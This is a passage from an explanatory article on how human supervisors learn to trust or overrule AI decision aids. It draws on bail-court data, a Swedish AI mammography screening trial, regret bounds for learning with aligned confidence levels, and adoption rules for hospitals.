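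They applied the method to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decide whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to demand cash bail. The court learns how a person behaves after release without a deposit only if the judge chooses that option, so the outcome is missing when the judge intervenes by demanding cash bail. In the biopsy problem, it is missing when the supervisor doesn't order a biopsy. The machine was the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, and the data covered 1,891 first arrests.

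Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, by 5.6 percentage points, but made no fewer wrong decisions. The score alone and a large language model both did worse than the judges, in the score's case mainly because following it would have led to more needless bail. In the 2024 preprint of the article, Ben-Michael and colleagues report that judges who saw the recommendation demanded bail against it in 7.4% of cases. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the range for the score's performance relative to the judges' is therefore at most about 15 percentage points wide. The data were interim, and they present the results as an illustration of the method. A hospital could also learn little about a modern diagnostic system from a simple score used in a bail court.

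### What follow-up adds in a screening trial

The Swedish breast screening trial reported by Gommers and colleagues combined randomisation with follow-up, and one can estimate from its results how many of the cancers missed at screening were found during follow-up. With AI support, sensitivity was 80.5%, so the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women were 19.5% of all known cancers, and the radiologists must have found about 6.4 per 1,000 at screening. The same calculation for the group without AI (73.8% sensitivity and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000) gives about 5.0. Known cancers therefore total about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.7 without it.

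Groups formed at random should have had about the same number of cancers, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that more than one cancer per 1,000 women in the group without AI went undetected throughout the follow-up. If all the additional cancers count as misses, the sensitivity without AI was at most about 62%, and the trial understated how much the AI helped. But some of them may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case finding them was no benefit. Two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

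This kind of evidence also requires a very large trial. Even with nearly 106,000 women in two groups of similar size, the difference in interval cancers comes to about 11 women, which could easily be chance. A single hospital could not repeat such a trial for every new version of its software.

### How fast one can learn when every outcome is known

If follow-up or other records supplied every outcome, the supervisor could learn directly when to act, without first working out which type of machine she has. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, study how fast she could learn this. In their model, she has one of several levels of confidence that the patient has the disease, and the machine shows her its own level of confidence. She then decides, and learns the truth whatever she decided. Their example is doctors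 who start antibiotics before a laboratory culture is ready and see its result in any case.

They measure learning by regret, the total shortfall over T cases compared with someone who knew the best decisions from the start. Write |H| for the number of human confidence levels and |B| for the number of machine confidence levels. For any way of learning, there are situations in which expected regret grows at least in proportion to

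√(|H| × |B| × T).

What the supervisor learns about one combination of her confidence level and the machine's may not help her with the others. With four levels of her own and 13 of the machine's, she may have to learn 52 combinations separately.

She can learn faster if the two kinds of confidence are aligned. Perfect alignment means that the probability of disease never falls when her confidence, the machine's or both go up. The running example has this property. Under perfect alignment, the best rule for each level of her own confidence is a single cut-off on the machine's, and she acts above it. Regret then grows no faster than in proportion to

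√(|H| × T × log T),

and the number of machine confidence levels no longer matters. If |H| is small enough relative to T and the machine's confidence levels can be listed one by one, the limit improves to √(T × log T).

Learning cut-offs takes fewer cases because each outcome tests every possible cut-off at once. Suppose the machine gives a 40% chance of cancer and the patient turns out to have it. Any cut-off below 40% would have led to the right decision, and any higher one to the wrong decision. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning four cut-offs instead of 52 combinations reduces the cases needed for the same average shortfall by a factor of about 13.

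Alignment differs from calibration. When a calibrated machine gives cases a 70% chance of having a condition, for example, the condition is present in 70% of them. According to earlier work that Corvelo Benz and colleagues cite, a rational person who trusts a calibrated machine more when it is more confident may never make the best decisions. A hospital can measure alignment by recording its physicians' confidence along with the outcomes, and improve alignment by adjusting the machine's confidence values.

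Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning algorithms on data from two studies in which people played a card game or did tasks such as recognising sarcasm, with help from an AI. In seven of the eight settings, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even though alignment was never perfect. The exception was guessing incomes from census data, where the probability of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. These results show how quickly someone could learn from the data, not how quickly the participants did.

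None of this yet applies to a supervisor who sees the outcome only when she acts. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their lower limit on regret extends easily to that case, but they leave open how far alignment would help, calling the problem "significantly more challenging". One reason is that she can't easily detect a cut-off that is too high. If the right cut-off is 40% and she uses 60%, she sends home the patients between 40% and 60%, whose outcomes could show her the mistake, whereas if she uses 20%, she will learn from needless biopsies that it is too low.

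### When to adopt or reject the machine

De Véricourt and Gurkan want their results to guide decisions about whether to fully adopt or reject a machine. With the critical prevalences of the running example, their Theorems 3 and 4 imply that a hospital can draw the following conclusions from an unbiased supervisor's long-run behaviour.

| Share of patients with the disease | She keeps hesitating | She settles on overruling the machine | She settles on following the machine |
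|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Adopt it | Reject it | Does not happen |
| 33% to 65% | Does not happen | Reject it | Adopt it |
| Above 65% | Does not happen | Reject it | Get outside evidence first |

A hospital that doesn't want to adopt a machine merely because its supervisor keeps hesitating can run a silent comparison first. In the running example, having the supervisor decide alone for 80 patients, instead of continuing to alternate, does additional harm equal to about 6 needless biopsies. Adopting the better machine then prevents harm equal to about 85 needless biopsies per 1,000 patients, which offsets the additional harm after about 70 more patients.

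The advice to reject doesn't hold if the supervisor gives the machine's errors too much weight. A silent comparison is most useful when the disease is common and she has settled on following the machine. With the worse machine at 70% prevalence, the comparison would produce a drift of −0.095 and reach odds of 19 to 1 against the machine after about 30 patients.

In ESMT Berlin's announcement, Gurkan calls for "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively". A hospital needs this after it adopts a machine for a rare disease, because the supervisor's own biopsies will lower her confidence in the machine again. So the hospital has to either make following the machine a standing rule or give her the results of weighted random checks along with those of her own biopsies. These checks would also show whether a software update or a change in the patients had made the machine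 less accurate.
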